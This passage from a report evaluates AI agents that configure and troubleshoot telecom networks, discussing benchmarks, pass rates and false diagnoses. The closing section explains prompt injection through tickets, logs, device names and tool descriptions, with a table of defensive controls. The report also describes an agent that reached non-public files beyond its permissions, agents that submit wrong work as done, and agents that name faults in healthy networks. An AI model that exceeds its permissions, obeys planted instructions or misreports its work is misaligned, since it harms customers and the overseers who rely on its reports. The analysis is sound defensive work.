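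Some errors can also get past most gates, such as the order to restart six healthy base stations in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that checks and rollback limit the damage but cannot replace adequate knowledge of the network. This is the main argument against treating the model as a black box that good engineering can make safe, and the reason correctness stays at the top of the list even for an agent with strict gates.

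### Is the model's explanation evidence?

A common way to make an agent more transparent is to ask the model to explain its proposed changes step by step. These explanations are often persuasive, but Ericsson warns that they have the same reliability problems as anything else a language model writes. The model can give a sensible reason for a wrong diagnosis, or a reason that had little to do with how it reached its answer.

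A record of the agent's tool calls is stronger evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* writes this evidence trace as

$$E = ((\tau_1, y_1), \dots, (\tau_n, y_n))$$

where each $\tau$ is a tool call with its settings and each $y$ is the result that came back. Software outside the model can record the trace, so it does not depend on the model's account of itself. For the failing port, it would show when the agent read the error counters and what the numbers were.

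The trace proves what the agent read, but not that its conclusion follows from that evidence. Rising errors on a port could come from a failing optical module, a dirty connector or a damaged fibre. The survey recommends that an agent keep several explanations open and run at least one test that could refute the one it favours before making a change with wide effects. Here the agent could compare the strength of the light leaving the far end of the link with the strength arriving at the port. A large loss would suggest a problem with the fibre or a connector rather than the module.

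The explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. Ericsson suggests measuring how much a model's output changes when its input changes, and testers can check a diagnosis the same way by altering the fact it rests on. For example, they can give the agent a copy of the case in which the error counters read zero. If it still blames the optical module, the counters were not its reason, even if it said they were. If it changes its answer, the explanation has passed this test, but the original diagnosis may still be wrong.

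Explanations can be more trustworthy when they do not rely on the model's own account. Before an optimiser that saves energy in the radio network went live, Ericsson's researchers calculated how strongly each measurement influenced its decisions. After it went live, they used a second method to summarise its behaviour as rules, such as the traffic conditions under which it switches on an antenna. Engineers can compare these rules with the recorded decisions. This approach suits an optimiser with a few numerical inputs, but it is much harder to apply to a language model that has billions of parameters and reads tickets and logs.

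An engineer deciding on a change should therefore see the trace and the check results, with the model's explanation as a guide to both. The carrier should not consider the explanation when deciding whether to give an agent more authority.

### Claimed trust and proof

Pearce asks how much autonomy a carrier can safely give an agent if it cannot prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. A survey by TM Forum and IBM suggests that this is the usual situation. It put claimed trust at 72% and the ability to prove it at either 18% or 14%, depending on the account of the survey. Organisations reported both measures about themselves, so even the figure for proof could be too high.

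Published research gives carriers little evidence that an agent can be trusted with a network. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, which covers work up to August 2026, found 13 evaluated systems that use language models in network or IT operations. Eight only read data and diagnose problems. The other five propose changes or carry out limited ones, mostly in test environments. None of the evaluations covered the full sequence of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and rolling it back.

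Some of the missing proof is easy to obtain. A carrier can start keeping records while the agent still only gives advice, and use them to show what the agent did and whether it stayed within its permissions. Proving that the agent's changes can be reversed is harder, because someone has to make a bad change on purpose, preferably on a test network, and time the recovery. A small test network may also miss the problem that prolonged AT&T's outage, which appeared only when millions of phones tried to reconnect at once.

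## How reliably do agents configure networks?

In the most thorough test so far, the best agent configured small emulated networks correctly in about 85% of tasks. Other tests give much lower figures, mostly for older models. None of these tests covered the strongest models of late 2026 or took place on a carrier's network.

### Why text comparison misjudges an agent

The easiest way to grade a configuration is to compare it line by line with a reference written by an expert. But different sets of commands can produce the same network behaviour, so an agent can lose marks for a sound solution that differs from the reference. For example, an engineer can steer traffic onto one of two links by raising the preference for that link or lowering it for the other. A configuration can also score well because it matches the reference almost everywhere, yet fail because of one wrong address.

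Text comparison also ignores the state of the device. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives the example of a command that turns on OSPF, a protocol routers use to share information about what they can reach. Even a correctly spelled command fails if the port has no address yet. The paper adds that published reference answers can end up in a model's training data. A single comparison also cannot show how an agent behaves over many steps, or whether its configuration would work if someone applied it again.

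Researchers therefore run the configuration on an emulated network of software routers, which run on ordinary servers and are joined by virtual links. The agent enters commands, reads the replies and corrects its mistakes. The grader then measures what the network does, such as which link the traffic takes. The agent can make a serious mistake there without disconnecting real users.

### NetConfArena

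*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 96 task templates based on configuration exercises from vendor manuals, tutorials and community labs. A language model drafted the tasks and their tests, human reviewers corrected them, and scripts ran each reference solution in the emulator to confirm that it passed. Each template has five instances with different addresses, router names or link types, 480 in total.

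Most of the templates cover BGP, the protocol that separate networks use to exchange routes, or MPLS, which forwards traffic by labels and is common in carriers' transport networks. None covers the radio network or the mobile core.

The agent can read the current configuration, apply commands, run a diagnostic command, wait for the network to settle, or submit its work. It gets 20 turns and takes one action per turn, though an action can cover several routers. After the run, the grader applies tests that the agent has never seen. Each test sends a diagnostic command to a router and checks the reply against a fixed rule, such as whether the best route to a destination uses the required link.

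Liu and colleagues tested four models: Qwen3 with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro. They ran each model with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before it acts. Each of the eight settings covered 480 instances, for a total of 3,840 runs.

| Model | Thinking | Average share of checks passed | Tasks with every check passed | Similarity to the reference text (F1) |
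|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 0.508 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 0.457 | 9.4% | 0.582 |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 0.656 | 23.3% | 0.684 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 0.728 | 42.1% | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 0.914 | 65.6% | 0.759 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 0.933 | 79.4% | 0.739 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 0.961 | 85.2% | 0.796 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 0.862 | 73.8% | 0.692 |

The last column gives the similarity between each model's configurations and the reference. A buyer relying on these scores would have rated Qwen3 32B without thinking and V4 Pro with thinking about equal, at 0.684 and 0.692, even though V4 Pro completed three times as many tasks.

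V4 Pro's best setting passed 85.2% of tasks but averaged 0.961 on the checks, because the average includes partial credit. A run that passes nine of a task's ten checks scores 0.9 but counts as a failure in the pass rate. About 71 of the 480 runs failed, and the two figures imply that these runs passed roughly 74% of their checks on average. The pass rate is more useful to a carrier because the checks usually cover parts of a single request, and a route that exists but sends traffic over the wrong link does not fulfil that request.

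V4 Pro submitted a wrong configuration in 3.3% of runs. The other failures, about 11.5% of runs, happened because the agent ran out of turns, so a higher limit might have prevented some of them. In another 12% of runs, the network was already correct when the turns ran out, but the agent had not submitted.

An agent that runs out of turns does little harm, provided that software detects the failure and alerts an engineer before anyone relies on the half-finished change. A wrong submission is worse because the agent has reported that the job is done. About one in 23 of V4 Pro's submissions was wrong, which is too many for a carrier to accept them without checking.

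### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues describe four kinds of failure and give examples, but do not report how often each occurred. The most obvious is a lack of knowledge. One task required an agent to combine several routes into a single summary in RIP, an older routing protocol. The agent used a workaround from other protocols instead of RIP's own command. This did not produce the summary, and the extra changes disrupted settings that the task needed.

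Some agents delayed making changes until they ran out of turns. In one BGP task, an agent kept checking the state of its connections to neighbouring routers without finishing setting them up. The DeepSeek agents, which did best, also checked often. Diagnostic commands made up 52% to 59% of their actions, not counting submissions and reads of the configuration. Successful agents, however, use the results to decide what to change.

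Others stopped early. With thinking on, V4 Pro sometimes wrote several actions in one turn, which the interface does not allow. After the error message, it submitted the task without having changed anything. This happened in 7.9% of its runs and explains much of why thinking made the strongest model worse. The software around the model could easily prevent this failure by rejecting empty submissions and prompting the model again.

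The fourth kind, which is harder to spot, occurred when an agent replaced details in the task with its own. In one case, it discarded the link addresses it had been given and designed a new scheme. The new scheme was consistent and would have looked reasonable to a reviewer who did not have the original request at hand. On a live network, though, the equipment at the other end of a link would probably still expect the original address. Liu and colleagues suggest a gate that checks whether a command would overwrite an address or another fixed detail from the task.

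### Harm that a final check can miss

NetConfArena tests for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbids it. Liu and colleagues warn that a configuration could therefore pass every test while leaking routes to another network or cutting off a destination outside the task. So the share of changes that were both correct and harmless may be lower than 85.2%.

The tests also check only the network's final state. In one run that Liu and colleagues print in full, the agent had to set three routing policies on four routers. On its fifth turn, it entered a rule that the device accepted without an error. The rule replaced one of the agent's earlier rules, because both applied to the same port and direction, and left one router without a route to a destination it was supposed to reach.

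The agent waited 30 seconds, read the routing tables and found both problems. It repaired them and submitted on turn 19, and the network passed every test. This is a good result in a lab, but on a live network, customers behind the affected router could have lost service while the agent was finding its mistake.

Zhou, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *NetArena*, address this by scoring safety separately from correctness and checking it after every step:

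$$\text{safe} = 1 \quad \text{only if} \quad s_t \models C \quad \text{for every } t = 1, \dots, T$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the network after step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the set of constraints, such as a ban on interrupting a working service. The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". By this rule, a run in which the agent breaks a connection and then restores it is unsafe, even if the final network is perfect.

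NetArena generates new tasks automatically, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers. The tasks require agents to plan data centre capacity, repair routing faults, and repair the rules that control which programs in a cloud application may talk to each other. Zhou and colleagues tested five agents built on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. On large sets of realistic tasks, the agents averaged only 13% to 38%. In one routing task, an agent assigned the wrong addresses and broke working connections.

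These models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. A finding about sample size is more likely to still apply. On 150 of the cloud tasks, two agents looked about equally correct and equally safe, but on 2,000 tasks one of them was clearly less safe. A carrier that compares two products on a few dozen changes could easily choose the less safe one.

NetArena's routing tasks are also simple. Liu and colleagues point out that the tasks use a single router and ordinary Linux commands rather than a vendor's command line. NetConfArena has several routers and realistic commands, but no safety score for each step. A benchmark with all three would be more useful to a carrier than either of these. Zhou and colleagues themselves caution that success in an emulator does not show that an agent is ready for deployment, because real networks have missing measurements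 and hidden dependencies.

### Applying a configuration twice

A configuration that works the first time may cause problems when it is applied again. This matters because automation often reapplies settings when devices have drifted from them, and an agent may resend commands when it cannot tell whether they took effect.

Twabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with four lines of OSPF configuration. One line stops the router from looking for OSPF neighbours on all its ports, and the next makes an exception for the port that needs them. This is harmless on a new router. On a working router, the first of these two lines briefly stops OSPF messages on that port, and the neighbour may treat the link as failed and stop using it.

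NetAgentBench therefore runs the agent's whole sequence of configuration commands a second time, starting from the finished network, and checks whether the network still meets the request. This is a sensible test, but the published results do not show how often agents pass it, because NetAgentBench reports only a total that combines it with measures of completeness and valid commands. The test also examines the network after it has settled, so it would probably miss the brief interruption in the paper's own example.

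The benchmark has five tasks, two of which involve finding and repairing a fault. An agent gets up to 100 turns and 30 minutes on routers that run open-source software. Over 75 runs for each model, GPT-5 succeeded in 24%, Qwen3-Coder-30b in 12%, Llama 3.3 in 6.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next in 5.3%. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of runs on the easiest task, a RIP network of four routers, but in 13.3% on the OSPF tasks and 16.7% on the BGP tasks.

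Twabi and colleagues also counted "meltdowns", in which an agent's behaviour becomes unproductive or destructive. GPT-5 had the most, in 38.7% of runs, partly because it kept trying longer. Llama 3.3 had the fewest, at 21.3%, but it stopped after an average of 3.6 turns. The definition is rather broad, since it includes ten diagnostic commands in a row, which a careful engineer might enter before changing a router's configuration. Three destructive commands within five are a better warning sign, and this pattern accounted for much of GPT-5's total. A carrier could use software to detect this pattern and suspend the agent's write authority.

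Newer models probably explain some of the rise from 24% in April to 85% in August, but the two benchmarks have no model in common, and their tasks, router software and limits all differ. Five tasks are also a narrow basis for judging any agent.

### Ten changes in a row

A pass rate of 85.2% sounds better than it is for work that consists of many changes. If each change succeeds with probability 0.852 and the failures are independent, the chance that ten in a row all succeed is

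$$0.852^{10} \approx 0.20$$

So there would be about an 80% chance that at least one of the ten changes fails. For a 90% chance that all ten succeed, each change would need a success probability of $0.9^{1/10} \approx 0.99$, or about one failure in 95 changes.

Failures are rarely independent, however. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 85.2% of the kinds of change a carrier needs and always fails at the rest. If the carrier picks one kind at random and has the agent make that change on ten routers, there is an 85.2% chance that all ten changes succeed and a 14.8% chance that all ten fail. The average failure rate is the same as if failures were independent, but ten failures together could be much worse than ten scattered ones, because a backup router may fail along with the one it is meant to replace.

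NetConfArena's results fall between these two cases. Some of the variation in scores came from differences between protocols and templates, which is consistent with agents being good at some kinds of change and bad at others. But in the median setting, 57% of the variation was between instances of the same template, which differ only in details such as addresses. Part of that may be due to chance in the model's answers. Either way, one success at a type of change is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

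Changes can also affect each other. In the OSPF tasks, Twabi and colleagues saw early mistakes spoil the steps that depended on them. One failure can therefore become several, although the chance that all ten changes succeed stays the same, because the first mistake already makes the series fail. An unnoticed side effect can lower that chance. Every benchmark task starts from a fresh network, but the tenth change on a live network has to work with whatever the first nine left behind.

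The calculation also leaves out gates, which could stop some of the bad changes and let the agent try again.

### TeleYAML and the telecom leaderboard

The GSMA, the worldwide association of mobile carriers, has a configuration test called TeleYAML. It contains 300 plain-language requests for a 5G core, such as setting up a subscriber or a network slice. The model must turn each request into a configuration file in YAML, a structured text format. A second language model compares the file with a reference solution and grades it from 1 to 10.

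In October 2025, GSMA (2025) reported scores of 27.07 for GPT-5 and 26.67 for Grok-4-fast, presumably converted from grades to a scale of 100. Most models scored between 25 and 30. Powell concluded in *GSMA Open-Telco LLM Benchmarks ranks frontier AI models for Telco AI* that models still struggled to turn requests into valid configurations.

Those scores are now out of date, and they were hard to interpret even when they were new. In TeleYAML, a language model judges the files against a reference solution, and no network ever runs them. Large and small models also scored about the same, which is unusual for a test of skill. One possible reason is that the models did not know the exact format the files required. GSMA found that mid-sized telecom models performed nearly as well as the best models when given the format and some examples. An agent with tools could look these up.

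GSMA also runs a public ranking, the Open Telco AI leaderboard, which it launched in November 2024 with Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and Huawei's Paris research centre. The third release came out in March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *Open Telco AI Leaderboard Release 3 launched at MWC Barcelona*. GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Scores* ranks 83 models by their average score on seven benchmarks. These cover general telecom knowledge, mathematics, reading tables and standards, two open radio systems, and diagnosing faults from logs (TeleLogs). They do not include TeleYAML, which tests configuration, so the ranking does not measure how well models configure networks.

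Models trained further on telecom text now lead the ranking. Khalifa University's TelecomGPT-R1 took first place on 22 June 2026 with an average of 89.6% (Middle East AI News, *Khalifa University built AI model tops global telco leaderboard*, 2026). A month later, AT&T announced OTel 2.0, which it trained with the chipmaker AMD and help from GSMA (Le Maistre, *AT&T unveils new open telco AI model*, 2026). OTel 2.0 is Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, trained further on 400 billion tokens (pieces of words) of telecom text. Powell reports in *AT&T's OTel 2.0 is now live* that it topped the leaderboard and that telecom-trained models held the top three places.

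This is good evidence that a fairly small model can learn a lot about telecoms from extra training. A carrier can also run such a model on its own servers, which keeps network data in-house. But the ranking is weak evidence of whether OTel 2.0 would configure a router better than a larger general model. The organisers also have ties to the winners. Khalifa University helped to found the leaderboard, and GSMA supplied some of OTel 2.0's training text, including 3GPP standards. Several of the benchmarks also draw on 3GPP documents. This overlap could favour these models over rivals that know less about the documents but reason better about networks, though it is no sign of cheating.

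The scores may depend on how the tests are run. A user named htkong pointed out in *Questions about this leaderboard* that two Open Telco leaderboards gave quite different scores for the same models, including GPT-5.

*Telcos step up to the AI model challenge* (Pearce, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Naresh Chouhan of GSMA still warned that the leading general models, although improved, do not perform well in telecom settings. By then, 18 carriers had joined GSMA's Open Telco AI programme, which promotes telecom-specific models. Chouhan may be right, but the leaderboard does not measure configuration, so it cannot show whether his warning applies to that task.

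GSMA offers two simulated networks that allow a more direct test, because agents can work with live equipment software instead of answering questions. One is a complete 5G network in 15 software containers, where an agent can change the core's settings and measure the effect on performance. Unlike NetConfArena, it covers equipment that only mobile carriers have. The March leaderboard includes no scores from either simulation.

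The newest model tested in NetConfArena, NetAgentBench or NetArena is DeepSeek V4, which was released as a preview in April 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better, but they have no published results on these tests. Liu and colleagues have released their software and tasks, so a carrier could test a current model in its own network lab, after adding its vendors' routers and checks for everything that a change must not affect.

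## How reliably do agents diagnose faults?

In a benchmark from August 2026, three agents scored above 0.9 out of 1 on real faults in small test networks when the trouble ticket was accurate. When the ticket was wrong and the network was healthy, they reported a fault in 11% to 24% of the cases they answered. Other agents did much worse on harder cases drawn from real maintenance work.

### A search among explanations

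Root-cause analysis means finding the fault that explains a set of alarms or complaints. Several faults can cause the same symptom, so an agent has to look for evidence that separates the competing explanations. Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, write this as a choice of the most probable cause:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ p(c \mid U, Y, s)$$

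Here $C$ is the list of possible causes, $U$ is the network's settings, $Y$ is the measurements and $s$ is the symptom. The answer $\hat{c}$ is the most probable cause in $C$ given $U$, $Y$ and $s$. If $C$ does not include "nothing is wrong", the answer will be a fault whatever the measurements show.

An agent usually starts with a ticket or some alarms and then decides what to read next, such as connectivity tests, packet counters, routing tables, device logs or settings. *Towards a Playground to Democratize Experimentation and Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) shows part of one such search. An agent using DeepSeek-R1 had to find a link that was losing packets in an emulated network of four switches. It first tested which computers could reach each other and found that the first could reach the second but not the third, which left two suspect links. The agent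 then read the packet counters on the ports along that path, and after 15 steps it named the switch at one end of the faulty link.

Wang and colleagues count this diagnosis as a success, although they had injected the loss in the outward direction and the agent suspected the traffic coming back along the link. A technician would still have gone to the right cable, but an agent with write authority might have changed the wrong port.

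### TeleLogs: all the data at once

TeleLogs, a test in GSMA's collection, tests only whether a model can choose the right explanation for a fault. The model receives all the data in one prompt, so it does not have to decide what to read. The data come from Sana and colleagues' simulation of a car carrying a phone through a 5G network. When the phone's download speed falls below 600 megabits per second, the model has to pick one of eight causes, such as an antenna that points too far down or a car going faster than 40 km/h.

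In one example, the data speed drops to 0.14 megabits per second and recovers after the phone switches to another cell. The model rules out the car's speed (at most 34 km/h), the distance to the antenna (under 100 metres) and frequent switching between cells (the phone switched only once). It concludes that the phone should have moved to the faster cell earlier.

Without extra training, two small Qwen2.5 models scored 11% and 12%, about the same as guessing randomly among eight causes. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters scored 34%. Sana and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 on worked diagnoses and rewarded it for correct answers, which raised the 32-billion-parameter version's score from 19% to 96%. The trained model still scored 93% after they renumbered the causes and reordered the tables.

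AT&T had similar success in 2025 with a tuned model of only 4 billion parameters, which beat GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 on TeleLogs, according to GSMA's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge Launches to Transform Network Reliability*. GSMA's 2026 leaderboard averages TeleLogs scores with those from six other tests, so a high rank on it is weak evidence of skill at diagnosis.

The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge tested how well such training carries over to new data. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ran it on the competition site Zindi from November 2025 to February 2026. Participants tuned Qwen models of three sizes to answer TeleLogs questions. The organisers then reran the leading entries and tested them on a dataset the competition had not used. Both scores are in meganomaly's *Evaluation Complete* (2026), the results thread on Zindi.

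| Model size (parameters) | Team | Competition score | Unused dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | Greenpark (winner) | 90.8% | 47.6% |
| 32 billion | Netis | 89.1% | 31.2% |
| 7 billion | islab_snu (winner) | 90.5% | 53.6% |
| 7 billion | Tele-LLM | 92.4% | 43.8% |
| 1.5 billion | gopher (winner) | 79.2% | 20.5% |
| 1.5 billion | TD | 89.6% | 12.0% |

Every score fell by at least 36 points. Part of the drop may come from a change of format, since the rules in Zindi's *The AI Telco Troubleshooting Challenge by ITU* (2025) had specified private questions with differently structured data and some general knowledge. But a carrier should also expect a drop unless it tunes the model on its own faults, because its data would differ from the training set too.

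According to a participant in the thread, gopher, the winner among the smallest models, made its diagnoses with XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, and used the Qwen model only to write the explanations. An engineer reading gopher's output would therefore have seen a reasoned explanation from a model that had not made the diagnosis. The organiser replied that the other entries of that size either failed to reproduce their scores or did poorly on new data.

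### NIKA: a fault in every test

*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) introduces NIKA, a benchmark that tests whether agents can detect a fault, locate it and identify its cause. Its 640 incidents cover 54 kinds of problem, including broken links, wrong settings, overloaded devices and attacks. NIKA injects a fault into an emulated network, gives the agent more than 30 tools to investigate it, and compares the agent's answer with the injected fault.

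| Model | Noticed a problem | Found the location | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

For these results, each model attempted 150 incidents twice. GPT-5 located 97% of link failures but only 58% of the problems caused by overloaded resources. In the harder cases, it tended to give a vague answer such as "link unstable", even when the error counters indicated a deeper cause. Problems were about as easy to detect in networks of 101 devices as in networks of 11, but harder to locate.

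The scores in the first column don't penalise false alarms, because every NIKA incident contains a fault. A program that always answers "something is wrong" would score 100% and beat GPT-5. Researchers who tune an agent to do well on NIKA may therefore make the agent too quick to report faults.

*SADE* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that did well on NIKA by following a procedure from the equipment maker Cisco. The agent first tests whether the devices can reach each other. If it finds no problem, it scans the network layer by layer, matches any symptom to a family of faults and opens one of 15 written guides. On 523 incidents, its F1 score for the root cause was 0.77, compared with 0.55 for Anthropic's Claude Code using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simpler agent with GPT-5 scored 0.40. The deeper scan makes sense because many faults do not break connectivity,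 but it also means that on a healthy network the agent keeps looking for faults after the first test finds none.

### Cases from real maintenance work

*CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly from Huawei, contains 126 diagnosis tasks built from real maintenance cases, with sensitive details removed. The agent types diagnostic commands, and the software replays recorded replies from Huawei, Cisco and H3C devices. An answer is correct only if it names every faulty device, component and cause.

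OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.5, solved 47.6% of the diagnosis tasks, and Claude Code solved 34.9%. Human experts solved 81%, taking 40 to 60 minutes per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.5%, although it had passed 85% of NetConfArena's configuration tasks. The software around the model differed between the two tests, but a carrier still cannot infer an agent's skill at diagnosis from its skill at configuration.

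Codex solved 67% of the tasks with few vendors and device types but 39% of those with many. In 19 tasks where it could not run the command that would reveal the fault directly, its accuracy was 37%. It rose to 74% when Yan and colleagues made the direct evidence available. A carrier that restricts an agent's read tools for security may therefore get more wrong diagnoses.

In 47 of its 60 correct answers, Codex skipped at least one check that the experts considered necessary. This measure is strict because only the experts' route to the answer counts. Still, an engineer would have little reason to approve a repair if the agent had not ruled out the alternatives. Like NIKA, CTBench contains no healthy networks.

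### FaulT-Bench: when the ticket is wrong

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on trouble tickets that may be wrong. It has 200 scenarios on eight emulated networks of 4 to 32 devices, and each scenario begins with a written ticket. In 80 scenarios, the ticket describes a real fault accurately. In 24, it blames a healthy device for a real fault, and in another 24 it gives the wrong cause. The remaining 72 have false-premise tickets, which report faults in networks that the researchers had checked and found healthy.

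The table compares SADE, Claude Code and ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. SADE and Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ReAct used GPT-5. Each agent had the same 22 tools and 20 turns, and attempted every scenario three times. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the runs that produced an answer.

| Ticket | Scenarios | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct | All three |
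|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80 | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.941 | 0.932 |
| Blames the wrong device | 24 | 0.948 | 0.993 | 0.931 | 0.957 |
| Gives the wrong cause | 24 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.850 | 0.911 |
| False premise | 72 | 0.745 | 0.870 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

Misleading tickets did little harm as long as there was a real fault to find. If a ticket blames a switch but the routing program on another device has stopped, the agent soon finds the stopped program through its own tests.

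On the healthy networks, SADE reported a fault in 24% of the runs it answered, ReAct in 16% and Claude Code in 11%. Claude Code ran out of turns without answering more often than ReAct did, so its lead over ReAct is smaller when unanswered runs also count as failures. By that measure, Claude Code was right in 82% of runs, ReAct in 81% and SADE in 74%.

The agents usually had the evidence they needed. Their records show that they disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found something unusual but harmless and named it as the cause. SADE did this most often, even though it had been the best of the three on NIKA. Its guides help it find real faults, but they also give it more things to blame when the network is healthy. SADE also received the highest marks of the three for its reasoning on false-premise tickets, so a well-documented investigation can still lead to a needless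 repair.

### The same false report in six wordings

Tseng and colleagues tested whether wording matters by rewriting each false-premise ticket in five ways while leaving the network unchanged. In one original ticket, the reporter says that a site's gateway drops out for a few seconds at random, and suspects a port on a particular router. In the "naive" version, the reporter makes the same complaint in everyday language and insists that the port is failing. In the "novice" version, the reporter apologises, describes the symptom and suggests no cause. The other three versions change the reporter's tone or certainty, or remove details such as addresses and device names.

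| Wording | Checkable details per ticket | Average score | Answered runs that report a fault | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, technical | 3.2 | 0.820 | 17% | 5% |
| Naive, certain of the cause | 2.1 | 0.820 | 16% | 9% |
| Naive, unsure | 2.1 | 0.638 | 35% | 19% |
| Naive, unsure, no details | 0.0 | 0.497 | 47% | 22% |
| Novice, apologetic | 1.9 | 0.675 | 31% | 11% |
| Novice, demanding | 1.9 | 0.714 | 28% | 13% |

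Tseng and colleagues highlight a 14.5-point drop from the original wording to the apologetic novice's, but their table shows a larger drop of 32 points for tickets without details.

Hesitant reporters misled agents more than confident ones did, even though language models tend to agree with their users. An agent can test the claim that a particular port is failing and reject it, but "something keeps cutting out" contains no specific claim to test. Claude Code was the most sensitive to this difference. Its false diagnoses rose from 7% with the certain naive reporter to 51% with the unsure one, and to 74% when the report gave no details. In that last case, it also left half of its runs unanswered. SADE's rate stayed between 20% and 34% throughout.

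A carrier could apply this result by designing its ticket form to ask for the affected device, the address and the time of the problem. These details take little effort to provide and give the agent something to check. The time is particularly important for intermittent faults, which FaulT-Bench does not really address. A gateway that passes every test now may still have failed an hour ago, so the right response may be to ask the reporter or keep measuring rather than declare the network healthy.

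### What the scores depend on

GPT-5-mini, a language model, grades the answers in FaulT-Bench, comparing each diagnosis with the known truth and a list of required points. Correctness on these counts for 70% of the score, and the quality of the explanation counts for 30%. The 0.82 average and the 14.5 points both refer to this combined score, so 0.82 does not mean that 82% of the diagnoses were correct.

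The model that grades the diagnoses can misread them or reward fluent writing, and Tseng and colleagues do not report how often engineers would agree with its grades. It also belongs to the same family as the model behind ReAct, though ReAct's low marks for reasoning do not suggest favouritism. The false-diagnosis rates are more reliable because each agent must state in a separate field whether it found an anomaly, so software can count the answers without a judge.

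The researchers wrote the tickets themselves, so real ones may be messier. Scores also varied between attempts, by at least half a point for 8% of the combinations of agent and scenario.

Newer models still seem to have this problem. In *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, Hè (2026) moved NIKA's incidents to a larger emulated network and added 40 healthy cases. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 reported a fault in almost all of the healthy cases. This is far worse than in FaulT-Bench, perhaps because Hè's agents had to name the faulty devices and the type of fault, which implies that a fault exists.

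Hè also gave the agents a tool that answers questions from a logical model of the network, which cut false alarms by a factor of two to three. If the unaided agents raised false alarms on nearly every healthy network, agents with the tool would still raise them on roughly a third to a half.

### Needless repairs in 1,000 tickets

Suppose a carrier receives 1,000 tickets and 300 of them concern healthy networks. The 30% share is an assumption, and the true share will vary between carriers. If the agent carries out a repair whenever it diagnoses a fault, the number of needless repairs is the number of healthy-network tickets multiplied by the false-diagnosis rate:

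$$300 \times 0.11 = 33 \qquad\qquad 300 \times 0.24 = 72$$

Claude Code has the lower rate and SADE has the higher. Both rates apply only to answered runs, so accounting for unanswered tickets lowers the results slightly, to about 29 and 71 needless repairs. If all 300 tickets lacked details, the three agents' average rate of 47% would give 141 needless repairs.

The number of needless repairs depends on both the agent and the share of tickets that concern healthy networks. If 600 of the 1,000 tickets concerned healthy networks, the two agents would make 66 and 144 needless repairs.

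Many of these repairs would be harmless, such as restarting a program that nobody is using. Others could cut off customers who had no problem before, while the person who wrote the ticket still has a broken phone or a bad cable at home. A simple software check could prevent many needless repairs by refusing a change unless a recent measurement confirms the reported problem, because the agents in FaulT-Bench had usually found that the reported symptom was absent before they blamed something else. The check would also block some repairs of intermittent faults, which an engineer would then have to handle.

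## How can an agent be steered or act beyond its permission?

An outsider can steer an agent by planting instructions or false measurements in the data it reads. An agent can also exceed its permissions without an attacker, as an OpenAI research agent did in June 2026 when it reached non-public files on an Australian government server. Carriers cannot rely on the model to prevent either problem, so most protection has to come from limits on the agent's accounts and tools.

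### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection occurs when a model treats text in the data an agent reads as an instruction. Ericsson traces the problem to the way programs assemble a model's input. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or the carrier, the user prompt contains the request, and the rest is data. Because the program joins all three into one input, a command planted in the data can override even the system prompt.

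Telephone networks once had a similar flaw. They sent control tones over the same line as the caller's voice, so people could make free calls by imitating the tones. Carriers solved this by moving the control signals to separate links. Ericsson considers the same separation impossible inside a language model.

Network operations offer many places to plant text, because much of the useful context is in work orders, manuals and handover notes.

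| Text the agent reads | Who could plant something in it | A control for that route |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble tickets | Anyone who can submit one | Pass on only fixed fields, such as device, port and time |
| Log fields | Anyone whose equipment contacts the network, because logs often copy names and messages sent from outside | Remove or mask the fields that outsiders fill in |
| Device names | Staff, contractors, and customers who name their own equipment | Replace names with inventory numbers |
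| Vendor documents | The vendor, or someone who has altered its files | Use only copies the carrier has approved |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier | Block a changed description until someone reviews it |

A carrier can add filters that look for suspicious text, but even a good filter has trouble with an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is

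$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

Newer models may resist more attempts to steer them, which would weaken Ericsson's June 2026 conclusion that no known defence is highly successful. But they would still read instructions and data in one stream, so a carrier would have to measure the improvement for each model and could not assume that any model resists every attempt.

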